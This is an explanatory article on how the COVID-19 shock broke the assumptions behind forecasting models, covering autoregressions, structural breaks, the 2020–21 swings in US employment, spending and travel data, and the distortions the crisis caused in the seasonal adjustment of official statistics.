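# How COVID-19 broke the stability of behavioural and economic data, and what that did to forecasting and prediction models

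## What a forecasting model assumes about its data

Travel, footfall, employment, spending and market prices had moved in fairly regular ways for decades until governments closed shops, schools and borders in March 2020. The figures then changed abruptly, by amounts with no precedent in the records. Central banks, retailers, power companies and lenders were running models fitted to the earlier data, and many of those models went badly wrong. Refitting them later was also difficult, because the newer data contained a few months unlike any others. The ideas needed to understand both problems come from statistics and econometrics, and most of them are older than the pandemic.

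A time series is a sequence of measurements of the same thing at regular intervals, such as monthly unemployment or daily electricity demand. To forecast one, an analyst uses a stretch of past values, called the training sample, to estimate the numbers in a formula. The formula then turns the latest known values into a prediction of the next ones.

### Autoregressions

One of the simplest formulas in wide use is the first-order autoregression,

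y(t) = c + φ·y(t−1) + error

In this model, this month's value is a constant c, plus a multiple φ (phi) of last month's value, plus an unpredictable error that averages zero. Analysts usually choose c and φ by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared errors over the training sample. Suppose that gives c = 20 and φ = 0.8. If last month's value was 90, the forecast for this month is 20 + 0.8 × 90 = 92. Feeding 92 back in gives 93.6 for the next month, then 94.9, and the forecasts keep rising towards 100, where the formula gives back the value put into it. This limit, c/(1 − φ), is the long-run average of the series.

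The series returns to a long-run average only if φ lies between −1 and 1. *ARIMA models*, a chapter of Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos's online OTexts forecasting textbook, restricts φ to this range. If φ = 1 and c = 0, the series is a random walk, which has no average to return to, and the forecast is the last observation.

A forecast usually needs a measure of uncertainty as well as a single number. If the errors in the training sample had a standard deviation of 1, about 95% of outcomes should fall within 2 of the forecast, so the 95% prediction interval around 92 runs from 90 to 94. A density forecast gives a probability distribution over the possible outcomes. Here it could be a bell curve centred on 92, with about a 2% chance of a value below 90. Intervals for later months are wider because errors accumulate, but in this example they never grow beyond about ±3.3, since the effect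 of each error shrinks by a fifth every month.

A vector autoregression (VAR) does the same for several series at once. Each series has its own equation, which contains the past values of every series in the system. OTexts' *Vector autoregressions* gives the example of income and consumption, which affect each other. Australia's government sent households cash in December 2008, retailers reported strong sales, and incomes rose in turn. A two-series VAR forecasts next quarter's income and consumption from this quarter's values of both. The number of coefficients grows quickly with more series, and five series with three past values of each need 80. Each forecast also feeds into the other equations at the next step, so a disturbance in one series spreads to the forecasts of all of them.

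### What has to stay the same

The textbook *Introduction to Time Series and Forecasting* argues that to make predictions, "we must assume that something does not vary with time". This assumption is usually called stationarity. A series is stationary if its statistical properties stay the same over time. Duke University's course notes *Stationarity and differencing* list these properties as the mean, the variance, and the autocorrelation, which is the correlation of the series with its own past.

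Few economic series meet that standard in raw form, because they grow and vary with the seasons. Analysts therefore transform them, for instance by using the change since last month or since the same month a year earlier. The growth rate then has to hold steady instead of the level. Hyndman makes the same point in *Why are some things easier to forecast than others?*, a post on R-bloggers. Forecasters normally assume that things will keep changing in the way they have been, not that nothing will change, so that a volatile environment stays volatile.

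In practice, four things have to carry over from the training sample to the future: the level of the series (or its growth rate), its seasonal pattern, the typical size of the errors, and the relations between variables. An autoregression represents each of these with one or more numbers. The pandemic disturbed all four, sometimes in the same series.

### Ways for a series to go wrong

The invented series below have the same first three months. In month 4 something happens to all but the first.

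| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 100 | 101 | 101 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 101 |
| Single outlier | 100 | 101 | 101 | 60 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 101 |
| Transitory change | 100 | 101 | 101 | 60 | 79 | 89 | 95 | 98.5 |
| Level shift | 100 | 101 | 101 | 60 | 59 | 59 | 60 | 61 |
| Larger errors | 100 | 101 | 101 | 100 | 90 | 90 | 100 | 110 |

All the rows share one base series, so any difference between them comes from the disturbance alone. That comparison is impossible with real data, which is one reason researchers simulate. Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026), in *SynForecast*, built a generator of artificial series on this principle, because in some older generators adding a break could also change the underlying random series.

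An outlier is an observation far outside the usual range that leaves later behaviour untouched. A transitory change fades over several periods, and a level shift is a lasting jump in the average. One formula covers all three. In JDemetra+'s *Linearisation with the TRAMO and RegARIMA models*, part of the documentation for the European Union's official seasonal-adjustment software, the transitory change decays exponentially: if the initial effect is −40, the effect k months later is −40 × δ^k. The table uses δ = 0.5. Setting δ to 0 gives the outlier, and setting it to 1 gives the level shift. (Names vary. The Reserve Bank of Australia calls the decaying kind a "trend correction".)

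In month 4 the three rows are identical, so nobody who sees a value of 60 on the day it arrives can tell which kind of event produced it. Every statistical office faced this problem in spring 2020. In its *Guidance on time series treatment in the context of the COVID-19 crisis* (26 March 2020), Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, told national offices to treat the first crisis observation as an outlier at least, and to reclassify it as a transitory change or a level shift once later data allowed. Eurostat added that calling the observation an outlier implicitly assumes the underlying trend is unaffected. It also expected that the true shape might fit none of the standard types, for example if the second quarter turned out worse than the first.

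In the last row of the table, the average is still 100, but from month 4 the movements are ten times as large. For this row, the autoregression above misses by −10, −2, +8 and +10 in months 5 to 8. The misses have no consistent direction, so the forecasts are not biased, but the prediction interval of ±2 is now far too narrow.

A standard test for forecast breakdown, by the economists Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi, compares a model's average loss (such as the squared error) after the training sample with its average loss inside it, and signals a breakdown if the difference is too large to be due to chance. *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure* (2018) explains that such tests respond both to a change in the relation between variables and to an increase in the noise around a stable relation. The review *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) concludes that a detected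 failure is not by itself a reason to abandon the model. If only the noise has grown, the coefficients may still be right.

A change in the relation between two variables can be seen only by comparing their data series. Suppose that for years unemployment rose by one percentage point for each 2% fall in output. If output then drops by 20% and unemployment rises by one point instead of ten, the relation has changed. *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?* (2023), by the Oxford economists Jennifer Castle and David Hendry for the Economics Observatory, describes something close to this in Britain. The government's furlough scheme paid firms to keep staff who had no work to do, so the collapse in output did not bring the usual job losses. An econometric model based on the earlier relation predicted a large jump in unemployment that did not happen, and its forecasts recovered only after Castle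 and Hendry's team added a term for the scheme.

A structural break is any change in the process behind a series after which a previously fitted model no longer describes the data. Level shifts, changed relationships, new seasonal patterns and lasting changes in error size all count, but a single outlier does not.

### Why a shifted average keeps producing errors

These disturbances damage the forecasts to different degrees. On the outlier row, the autoregression's error is about −41 in month 4. It is +31 in month 5, because the formula now uses the outlier of 60 as last month's value, and by month 6 it is back to −0.2. On the level-shift row, the first error is the same, but the next four are −9, −8.2, −7.2 and −7. The errors will stay negative on average for as long as the analyst leaves c and φ unchanged.

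A little algebra shows why. Write m for the long-run average. The autoregression is then

y(t) − m = φ·(y(t−1) − m) + error

so the forecast always closes part of the gap between the latest value and m. If the true average moves to m* while the formula keeps m, the forecast closes the gap to the wrong place, and the average error each month is (1 − φ)(m* − m), or 0.2 × (−40) = −8. Longer horizons are worse. A twelve-month forecast made from a value of 60 comes to 97, nearly all the way back to an average that no longer exists.

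If φ changes but m does not, the extra error is the change in φ times last month's gap from the average. That gap is positive in some months and negative in others, so the errors are larger but cancel out over time. Only a wrong m makes the forecasts wrong in the same direction month after month.

Hendry and co-authors base a general account of forecast failure on this asymmetry. They call a shift in the average a location shift. In *The Implications for Econometric Modelling of Forecast Failure* (1997), Hendry and Doornik argued that failure depends only on what happens in the forecast period, and that nothing in the training sample can reveal it in advance. The main causes were unmodelled shifts in constants and trends rather than a badly specified model. A good model can therefore forecast terribly and a crude one well, so Castle and Hendry, in *Seeing into the Future* (2019), warn against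 judging a model's truth by its forecasts.

Many other models share the first-order autoregression's pull towards a built-in equilibrium. Writing for VoxEU in 2020, Castle, Jurgen Doornik and Hendry listed ordinary regressions, VARs, the large theory-based models that many central banks use, and the standard models of market volatility. Hendry (2004), in *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-Correction Models*, observed that after a shift these models' forecasts tend to move in the opposite direction to the data. On a chart, successive forecasts stick out from the actual series like a hedgehog's spines. In a well-known case, Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility kept forecasting a return to pre-2008 productivity growth long after that growth had stopped.

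The obvious remedy is to stop tying forecasts to the old average. The simplest version predicts that next month will equal this month. On the level-shift row, its errors after month 4 are −1, 0, +1 and +1, much smaller than the autoregression's. On the outlier row, however, its error in month 5 is +39, compared with +31 for the autoregression. A more refined version, which replaces the old trend with one estimated from recent data, cut the typical error of the British productivity forecasts from 3.63 to 1.21 in the Economics Observatory article. Methods of this type protect against lasting shifts but react more strongly to events that turn out to be temporary.

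A change in the month-to-month dynamics can also shift the level. In the formula with c, the average is c/(1 − φ), so if φ falls from 0.8 to about 0.67 and c stays the same, the average falls from 100 to 60. Hendry and co-authors (2023) found that in such cases a model with a step added for each past shift can describe history reasonably well and still forecast worse than one that ignores the shifts.

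### Models with many inputs

Many prediction models estimate an outcome from the features of a case rather than by extrapolating a series. A lender's model, for example, takes facts about an applicant and returns a probability of default. Say it has learned, correctly, that 5% of salaried borrowers and 10% of self-employed borrowers default. If the applicants go from 80% salaried to half and half, the overall default rate rises from 6% to 7.5%, but the model is still right about each group because only the mix of inputs has changed. Concept drift is a change in the relation between the inputs and the outcome. If salaried borrowers start to default at 8%, the model's 5% estimate is too low, even though it was trained on thousands of such borrowers.

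The lender can spot a changed mix of applicants at once from the applications, but can detect concept drift only when the outcomes arrive, which for loans may take a year or more. A changed mix can also do harm, because it can bring in kinds of applicant that were rare in the training sample, leaving little evidence to base predictions on.

### During the disruption and after it

Forecasters working during a disruption have very few observations of the new conditions and cannot know how long those conditions will last. They can influence how soon their forecasts stop missing, but they cannot avoid the first miss, because, as Castle and Hendry concede, no known method protects against a shift that comes after the forecast. Castle and Hendry illustrate this with an autoregression for British monthly GDP, fitted to 2017–2019. Its forecasts for 2020 would have been reasonable in an ordinary year,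 but the fall in GDP that spring dwarfed its prediction intervals.

Estimating a model afterwards, on data that include the disruption, is a separate problem that can last years longer than the first. Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar (2025), in *Forecasting interrupted time series*, call it a major challenge for forecasting teams. Least squares minimises the sum of squared errors, so one error of 40 counts as much as 1,600 errors of 1, and a few disrupted months can pull the coefficients away from values that fit all the other months. The disruption can also widen prediction intervals. In an artificial example by Castle and Hendry, a model that ignored a past level shift produced a prediction interval wider than the range of all the previous observations.

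## How far the series moved in 2020 and 2021

In an ordinary month, the US unemployment rate changes by about a tenth of a percentage point. It rose by 0.7 points in March 2020 and by another 10 points in April, to a record 14.7% (later revised to 14.8%). Lenza and Primiceri pointed out in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020* (2020) that the April rise was about a hundred times the typical monthly change.

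Weekly new claims for unemployment insurance in the US normally run at 200,000 to 300,000, and they reached about 650,000 at the worst of the 2007–09 recession. In 2020 they rose from 273,000 in the week ending 14 March to 2.9 million a week later and 6.1 million in the week ending 4 April (Stock and Watson 2025, *Recovering from COVID*).

Weekly payroll data and daily spending data show that employment and spending both collapsed in the second half of March 2020. In the monthly statistics, spending appears to collapse a month before employment because the two series cover different periods. The unemployment survey covers the week containing the 12th of the month, and in March the shutdowns were only starting that week. Consumption figures cover the whole month, so they fell by 6.6% in March and a further 11% in April. A VAR estimated on the monthly figures could therefore wrongly imply that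 jobs tend to follow spending.

US payrolls shrank by about 15% between March and April 2020, nearly 16 times the previous largest monthly fall. Real income rose by about 12% in the same month, three times the previous record, according to *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility* (Carriero, Clark and colleagues, 2022). In late March, Congress had authorised payments of up to $1,200 per adult and extended unemployment benefits. In most recessions jobs and income fall together, but that April they moved in opposite directions.

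Financial markets moved before most economic statistics did. Stock and Watson record a 32% fall in the S&P 500 index of large US companies from its peak on 19 February 2020 to its low on 23 March. The VIX, an index of the volatility that option prices imply for the next 30 days, more than quintupled between 18 February and 16 March. This rise in volatility is an example of the "larger errors" case from the invented series above. If price changes follow a normal distribution and their standard deviation grows fivefold, an interval that used to contain 95% of them will contain only about 30%.

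### 128 series on one scale

Stock and Watson put 128 monthly US series on a common scale. The series cover consumption, employment, industrial production, income, housing and orders. For nearly all of them they took monthly growth rates, subtracted the series' average for January 1970 to February 2020, and divided by its standard deviation over the same period. They flipped the sign of series that rise in recessions, such as unemployment. A value of −2 means the month was two standard deviations worse than the series' average.

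Each month the 128 values form a distribution, and the table gives the lowest value that three points of it reached in each recession.

| | 2007–09 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Median series | −1.2 | −3.9 |
| 25th percentile | −2.4 | −19.0 |
| 5th percentile | −3.6 | −62.7 |

The median fell about three times as far as in the financial crisis, and the 5th percentile about seventeen times as far, so the declines were very uneven across series. In the worst month for the median, half the series were less than 4 standard deviations below their averages. In the worst month for the 5th percentile, about six of the 128 series were more than 62 standard deviations below theirs.

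If a model's errors are normally distributed, a single series has about one chance in 6,300 of falling 3.6 standard deviations or more below its average in a given month, or about once in 520 years, so the financial crisis had already strained the assumption of normal errors. At 19 standard deviations the chance is about one in 10^80, and at 62.7 it is about one in 10^856. Probabilities this small are better read as evidence that the errors do not follow a normal distribution with a constant standard deviation. Either their typical size changed in March 2020, or very large errors were always more likely than a normal distribution implies. Most of the fixes that econometricians later proposed start from one of these two ideas.

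On this scale, including a single month at −62.7 raises the standard deviation from 1 to about 2.7. The squared deviations of all 602 months from January 1970 to February 2020 add up to about 602, and that one month adds 3,931, more than six times as much.

Stock and Watson removed some outliers from the data before March 2020 but none afterwards, which slightly lowers their measure of normal variation and so makes the 2020 values slightly larger. But they scaled by the variation of the series themselves. A forecasting model explains part of that variation, so its ordinary errors are smaller, and an unforeseen fall would look even more extreme measured against them. Neither choice matters much when the values are this large.

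### A very fast recovery, in three stages

According to the National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates US recessions, the 2020 recession lasted two months. The next shortest in its 170-year record lasted seven. Consumption grew by 14% in the two months after April, to within about 5% of its February level.

US unemployment fell with unprecedented speed. In earlier postwar expansions, the rate had fallen very regularly, by about a tenth of its current level each year. At that pace, it would have taken about thirteen years to fall from 14.8% in April 2020 to 3.9%, but it took twenty months. A model that accurately captured the earlier recoveries would therefore have forecast far too much unemployment.

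The unemployment rate fell quickly to 6.9% by October 2020, much more slowly until the following April, and then faster again to 3.9% at the end of 2021. Many other series in Stock and Watson's data followed the same three stages, though the dates differ by a month or two. A transitory change decays at a constant rate, so it can match the first stage or the later two, but not all three.

US GDP also returned to its pre-recession trend, which it had not done after any other recession since 1960. Euro area GDP did not return to its pre-recession trend.

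### Goods and services change places

In a normal recession households postpone buying cars and furniture but keep using most services, so spending on durable goods falls most. In 2020 spending on services collapsed, especially on restaurants, hotels, travel, entertainment and non-urgent health care. Durable goods fell too in March and April, but by June real spending on them was 9.4% above its February level, as people bought furniture and recreational equipment to use at home or outdoors. Over the first six months of the recovery, spending on durables grew at an annual rate of 80 log points (hundredths of a natural logarithm), compared with an average of 9 in earlier recoveries.

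Sales of toilet paper, disinfectant and alcohol spiked for one month in March, while most other spending was already falling. Shoppers were stocking up, largely by bringing forward purchases they would have made in April.

This reversal matters to anyone forecasting several series together. A dynamic factor model, which explains the movements of many series by a few common factors, had described earlier US recessions well. When Stock and Watson applied one estimated on the data before March 2020, it predicted too large a fall in goods consumption and much too small a fall in services, and for many variables it got the direction of change wrong. Total consumption and total employment, where the errors of the different sectors partly offset each other, gave it little trouble. A forecaster who checked only the totals could have missed the break in their components. (Stock and Watson trace the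 anomaly to a single new shock.)

Employment in hotels and restaurants also fell back after its first rebound. It shrank at an annual rate of about 5% between November 2020 and February 2021, while infections were high, and then grew strongly for the rest of 2021. At the same stage of earlier recoveries it had been growing slowly.

### Travel: a deep fall and a slow return

Travel statistics come mostly from operators and traffic counters, so they measure the fall directly. The table shows the percentage change in US travel from the same month of 2019. Its sources are the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Preliminary Air Traffic Data, April 2020* (2020), the Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Volume Trends* (2020) and the American Public Transportation Association's *Public Transportation Ridership Report* (2020), with later editions for later months.

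| 2020 | Air passengers | Miles driven | Public transport trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | +5.6 | +2.2 | +6.2 |
| February | +6.7 | +2.2 | +7.9 |
| March | −51.3 | −18.9 | −40.7 |
| April | −96.1 | −40.2 | −81.2 |
| May | −89 | −25.7 | −77.7 |

US airlines carried 3.0 million passengers in April 2020, down from 76.1 million a year earlier. That was the lowest monthly total since records began in 1974. The previous low was 14.6 million, in February 1975. In March, as the fall began, passenger numbers were already down to about the level of September 2001, the month of the 9/11 attacks, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Preliminary Air Traffic Data, March 2020* (2020). The Bureau of Transportation Statistics counted 7.9 million passengers in May.

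From January 2017 to February 2020, the year-on-year change in air passengers stayed between −2.3% and +8.8%, with a standard deviation of about 1.9 percentage points. April 2020 was about 54 standard deviations below the average for that period. Those 38 months were calm, and a longer period including 2001 would have a larger standard deviation, putting April 2020 fewer standard deviations below average. Miles driven had been steadier still, with year-on-year changes in 2019 between −0.5% and +2.3%. Their 40% fall was therefore also enormous relative to their usual movement, though smaller than the airlines' 96%.

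The three modes recovered at very different speeds. Road traffic was within 13% of its 2019 level by June 2020. Public transport trips recovered to 38% of their 2019 number by the third quarter, the American Public Transportation Association estimated, and then stalled, staying between 61% and 63% below 2019 in every month from July to December. They rose again in 2021, to 44% of the 2019 number by the second quarter and just over half of the pre-pandemic level by that summer, although a forecaster looking at those six flat months in January 2021 would have had good reason to call the drop a level shift. The UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, reported in *2020 passenger totals drop 60 per cent* (2021) that airlines worldwide carried 1.8 billion passengers in 2020, against 4.5 billion in 2019, which took air travel back to 2003 levels.

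### Repeated waves

British rail travel fell, partly recovered, and fell again. Passengers made 35 million journeys in April–June 2020, 133 million in July–September, 139 million in October–December and 80 million in January–March 2021, according to the Office of Rail and Road's *Rail journeys fall to lowest annual levels since 1872* (2021). An average quarter of the previous year had about 435 million. Because journeys were nearly stable in the second half of 2020, almost any method would have forecast a similar number or a further recovery for the next quarter, but journeys fell 42%.

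The mix of passengers also changed. Journeys on season tickets, which mainly commuters buy, fell to 16% of the previous year's number, while off-peak journeys fell to 27%. In the following year, April 2021 to March 2022, total journeys recovered to 990 million, or 57% of the level two years before.

Each wave reduced some kinds of travel more than others. Transport Scotland's *COVID-19 Transport Trend Data* (2021) records that in the first week of February 2021, rail journeys in Scotland were 90% below February 2020 levels and car journeys 45% below. In *All change?*, a survey that tracked travel in the UK, 10% of adults had travelled by train in February or March 2021, against 63% a year earlier. About as many people drove in that period as in the first lockdown, in spring 2020, but the share who had travelled as a car passenger was 54%, up from 43%. Travel in the first lockdown was therefore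 an imperfect guide to travel in a later one.

A series like British rail needs several level shifts in alternating directions, at dates that depended on infections and government decisions. The disturbance in this series fits none of the standard types, a possibility Eurostat had warned about in March 2020.

### What each percentage is relative to

Comparing a month with the same month a year earlier removes the seasonal pattern, but each disrupted month then affects two figures, its own and the one a year later. If a series falls by 40% and then recovers completely, its year-on-year change is −40% in the first year and +67% in the second. Shepardson reported for Reuters in *U.S. motor vehicle travel jumped by 55% in April over 2020 levels* (2021) that US drivers covered 55% more miles in April 2021 than in April 2020, but still about 20 billion fewer than in April 2019. Public transport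 trips in the second quarter of 2021 rose by 85% from a year earlier but were still less than half their 2019 number. Models of year-on-year growth therefore had a second set of extreme values in their data in spring 2021, even though travel was recovering gradually.

A fixed baseline avoids this but brings back seasonal differences. The British government's *Domestic Transport Usage by Mode* (2025) compares rail and London Underground use with the equivalent period of 2019, buses outside London with the third week of January 2020, and motor traffic with the first week of February 2020. The last two baselines are winter weeks. In the United States, Federal Highway Administration figures show that people drove about 18% more miles per day in July 2019 than in February 2019, so a February baseline would have made an ordinary July look like a large increase in driving.

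Indices based on phone locations have the same weakness, but more severely. Google published its Community Mobility Reports until October 2022, using data from people who had switched on location history. The reports gave the percentage change in visits to types of place such as shops, parks and transit stations, or in time spent there. The baseline was the median for the same day of the week over the five weeks from 3 January to 6 February 2020, so each region and type of place had seven baselines. Suppose a shopping street normally has 1,000 visitors on Saturdays and 500 on Tuesdays. If 400 people come on each day, the index is −60 on Saturday and −20 on Tuesday. Google therefore advised users not to compare weekends with weekdays.

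Google kept the baselines fixed and did not adjust them for the season. If a park normally gets 100 visitors on a January Saturday and 180 on a June one, a pandemic June Saturday with 120 visitors appears as a 20% increase, although attendance is a third below normal for June. Because each baseline also came from only five observations, all from one winter, forecasters could see from the reports that movement had fallen, and roughly when, but needed an older series to judge how unusual the fall was. Google recommended caution with comparisons over six months or more, because people move away and its classification of places changes. The same index value in April 2020 and a year later might therefore reflect different behaviour.

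## Seasonal adjustment: when the official figures themselves were distorted

Google did not remove seasonal patterns from its mobility figures, but statistical agencies remove them from most of the economic series that forecasters use. US construction firms employed 290,000 fewer people in January 2016 than in December 2015, mainly because of winter weather. In the seasonally adjusted series from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the fall is only 10,000. The agency makes this adjustment by estimating what a normal January looks like from several years of Januaries. The spring of 2020 was abnormal enough to change the estimate of a normal spring, and therefore the adjusted figures for more ordinary years.

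### How agencies estimate a seasonal pattern

Many governments use X-13ARIMA-SEATS (X-13 for short), a program from the US Census Bureau. It splits a series into a trend, a seasonal part and an irregular remainder. Hungnes, Skjerpen and colleagues (2024), in *Implications of not controlling for known events in seasonal adjustment*, describe the moving-average method at its core, which works roughly like this:

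1. The program fits an ARIMA model (a family that includes the autoregression), takes out calendar effects and any outliers, and forecasts another year of data so that the later averages do not run out of observations.
2. It estimates the trend with a moving average and removes it.
3. For each calendar month, it averages what is left over neighbouring years. With the shortest standard filter, the seasonal effect for April 2020 is 3/9 of that April's deviation from trend, plus 2/9 of the deviations in April 2019 and April 2021, plus 1/9 of those in April 2018 and April 2022.
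4. It removes the seasonal effects from the raw figures.

Averaging over neighbouring years lets the estimated pattern change gradually, for instance if schools break up for the summer a little earlier each year. It also lets an untreated collapse spread. Imagine a series that equals 100 every month, with no seasonal pattern at all, except that it drops to 60 in April 2020. Ignoring the smaller effect on the trend, step 3 gives these results:

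| April of | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw figure | 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Estimated seasonal effect | −4.4 | −8.9 | −13.3 | −8.9 | −4.4 |
| Adjusted figure | 104.4 | 108.9 | 73.3 | 108.9 | 104.4 |

The seasonally adjusted figures omit a third of the April 2020 collapse and make four ordinary Aprils look like small booms. In 2020 the program had to rely on forecasts for later Aprils, so its estimates could keep changing for years as real data replaced the forecasts.

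US payroll data show how the pandemic could distort seasonally adjusted figures for earlier months. Before adjustment, employment rose by 675,000 in March 2019, much of it from ordinary spring hiring. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics re-estimated its seasonal factors in the 2020 annual review, its usual safeguards gave an adjusted gain of 233,000 for that month. With extra precautions to keep the pandemic out, the gain was 168,000. Without those precautions, data from 2020 would have raised the adjusted gain for March 2019 by 65,000 jobs.

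### Jobless claims and the multiplicative factor

Agencies can express a seasonal effect as a ratio (a multiplicative factor) or as a fixed amount (an additive factor). Suppose unemployment insurance claims are normally 10% above average in a certain week. With a multiplicative factor, the agency divides the raw figure by 1.10, which removes 20,000 from 220,000 claims. If claims jump to 6.6 million, the same factor removes 600,000. An additive factor would remove 20,000 in both cases.

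Multiplicative seasonal factors usually work better than additive ones because seasonal swings tend to grow with the series. Evans and Doherty, in *Seasonal Adjustment Methodology for Weekly Unemployment Insurance Claims Data*, report that tests supported multiplicative factors for US claims before 2020. But the layoffs of March 2020 had little to do with the time of year, so there was no reason for the seasonal part to grow thirtyfold with the total.

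Fewer people than average file unemployment claims in spring, so the seasonal factors are below 1 and the adjustment raises the figures. In a normal spring week it adds 10–15%, or fewer than 30,000 claims, according to the Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress. For the week ending 28 March 2020, the Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2020) gives a raw figure of 6,015,821 and an adjusted one of 6,867,000. The adjustment added more than 851,000 claims, about four times the total for an ordinary week.

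In the following week, raw claims rose by 187,538 but adjusted claims fell by 261,000, because the seasonal factors implied a normal rise of 7.2%. That would be about 14,000 claims in an ordinary year, but it came to 432,645 when applied to 6 million. The adjusted figures therefore showed the peak a week too early.

BLS calculates the seasonal factors for weekly claims once a year, in advance, which made a quick change difficult. It had switched its own unemployment survey to additive factors months earlier, but a different part of the Labor Department publishes the claims figures. Axios' *Labor Department admits seasonal adjustment distorted unemployment data* quotes a trader's calculation that adjusted claims had averaged 21% more than raw claims over the previous three weeks. The gap had been similar a year earlier, at 21.5%, but it now represented about ten times as many people because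 claims had risen so much.

In late August, Reuters reported that the department would use additive factors from the following Thursday, 3 September. The department did not revise the earlier weeks at first, so the change created a break of its own. Haver Analytics' *New Seasonal Adjustment Complicates U.S. State Claims Data* (2020) recalculated the previous week on the new basis:

| Initial claims, week ending | 22 August | 29 August | Change |
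|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 825,761 | 833,352 | +7,591 |
| Adjusted, as published | 1,011,000 | 881,000 | −130,000 |
| Adjusted, additive in both weeks | 863,000 | 883,000 | +20,000 |

The published series improved sharply in a week when the actual number of claims rose slightly. A model that used those figures automatically would have treated the change of method as a real improvement.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics later settled on a hybrid of additive and multiplicative seasonal factors. According to its *Seasonal Adjustment for Weekly Unemployment Insurance Claims*, the series uses additive factors for the weeks ending 21 March 2020 to 19 June 2021 and multiplicative factors before and after. The agency will not revise the additive factors again. The revision to adjusted claims was large. The Department of Labor first reported 3.3 million for the week ending 21 March and 6.6 million for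 the week ending 4 April, while Stock and Watson's later data have 2.9 million and 6.1 million.

The same problem threatened the monthly unemployment count. *Time Series Responses to the COVID-19 Pandemic at BLS* (Monsell, 2021) describes a simulation in which unemployment rises by 20 million and stays there. Multiplicative adjustment produced figures that differed from the raw ones by 1–2 million, compared with a median difference of 400,000 over the previous ten years.

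Additive factors have the opposite weakness, which matters for series that collapsed. Suppose a hotel has 100 guests in an average month and 150 in a normal July, but only 20 in a lockdown July. Subtracting the usual July increase of 50 gives −30 guests, whereas dividing by 1.5 gives about 13. Eurostat warned about this in its March 2020 guidance and told statistical offices to change the type of adjustment if it produced implausible negative values.

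### Keeping the pandemic out of the factors

To stop the leak, an agency can add an outlier term in step 1, a variable that equals 1 in April 2020 and 0 in every other month. In the invented series, its coefficient absorbs the whole −40, so no deviation is left for step 3 and the seasonal effect for April stays at zero in all five years. The program then puts the −40 back into the adjusted series, so April 2020 still shows the full drop, to 60.

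Eurostat's advice to start with an outlier relied on this mechanism. Eurostat told offices not to use a seasonal outlier, because that would imply a similar outbreak every spring. It recommended using economic information to choose the outliers and accepted purely automatic detection as second best. It also allowed offices to keep using factors projected from pre-crisis data.

Each month, BLS added an outlier term for the newest observation in each series from the US household survey, which produces the unemployment rate. It kept the term if the estimated effect was more than twice its standard error. When a series with multiplicative seasonal factors had its first pandemic outlier, BLS switched it to additive factors. A threshold of 2 flags about one ordinary month in twenty by chance. In early 2021, BLS raised it to 3.32 to avoid discarding too many observations as the economy reopened.

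The jump in state and city unemployment lasted more than a month, so BLS modelled it in its local series as a run of level shifts over successive months. Tiller, Oh and Liu, in *Adapting the Seasonal Adjustment of Local Area Unemployment Statistics*, tried different sequences and mixes of outlier types on 421 of these series. They chose among these combinations using information criteria, scores that reward a close fit and penalise extra terms.

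Flagging single months was not enough for the payroll figures. In its 2020 review, BLS ran the seasonal adjustment twice, once on data up to February 2020 and once on all the data. It used the first run for the figures up to February and the second for those from March onwards. The adjusted job loss for March 2020 was 1.68 million, compared with 1.49 million under the usual method. A year later, BLS replaced the two runs with a wider choice of outlier types. This improved the fit for 68% of the 834 series on the number of employees, but for only 34% of the 637 series on average hourly earnings, which the pandemic had disrupted less. BLS used the wider choice only for the series where it improved the fit.

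A month flagged as an outlier adds nothing to the estimate of the seasonal pattern. If people had permanently changed when they travel or shop, a program that set aside most of 2020 and 2021 would have been slow to pick it up. Choosing the wrong type of outlier can also distort the adjusted data in later years. Evans and Doherty had to replace level shifts in the claims model with single outliers and temporary changes for this reason, because the jumps had not been permanent.

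Some methods need less intervention. STL, which estimates the trend and seasonal pattern with local regressions, gives less weight to observations far from the pattern. In *COVID-19 and Seasonal Adjustment*, Abeln and Jacobs (2022) tested STL, X-13 and CAMPLET, their own method, which never revises an observation after adjusting it. CAMPLET extrapolates the series one period ahead and divides the error between the seasonal pattern and the rest of the series.

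Abeln and Jacobs applied X-13 and CAMPLET to Dutch quarterly GDP, and STL and CAMPLET to weekly US unemployment claims. On standard settings, both GDP methods put the adjusted figure for the second quarter of 2020 above the raw one, and they concluded that both methods needed changes to treat the quarter as an outlier. For claims, STL's adjusted figures matched the raw ones throughout the crisis, as Eurostat's advice implied they should, while CAMPLET treated part of the surge as a change in the seasonal pattern. The differences between the methods around the crisis were generally small.

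This is limited support for STL. X-13 and STL were never applied to the same series, and nobody knows the true seasonal pattern of either series, which is why Abeln and Jacobs called for simulations. Their data also ended in early 2021. They expected later revisions by X-13 and STL to make the crisis look shallower, because the programs would move part of it into the trend or the seasonal pattern.

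### Did the distortion last?

In spring 2022 the US labour market appeared to be weakening. The four-week average of seasonally adjusted initial unemployment claims rose by 53,000 between 2 April and 18 June, an increase that is rare outside recessions. In an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, *Initial unemployment claims appear stable over past several months*, Atkinson and Wei (2022) found that unadjusted claims had been roughly flat, as they were in the same weeks of 2017–2019.

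Researchers compared the current seasonal factors for unemployment claims with those in use in February 2020. The two sets matched up to 2014, then diverged increasingly towards 2020, with the largest gap in late March 2019. The seasonal adjustment program had evidently treated part of the 2020 spike as a new seasonal rise in spring layoffs. It therefore lowered adjusted claims in March and April of 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2022, and they rebounded each May and June. A model trained on these figures could have learned a spring dip that did not exist, and a forecaster extrapolating from April 2022 would have predicted rising layoffs.

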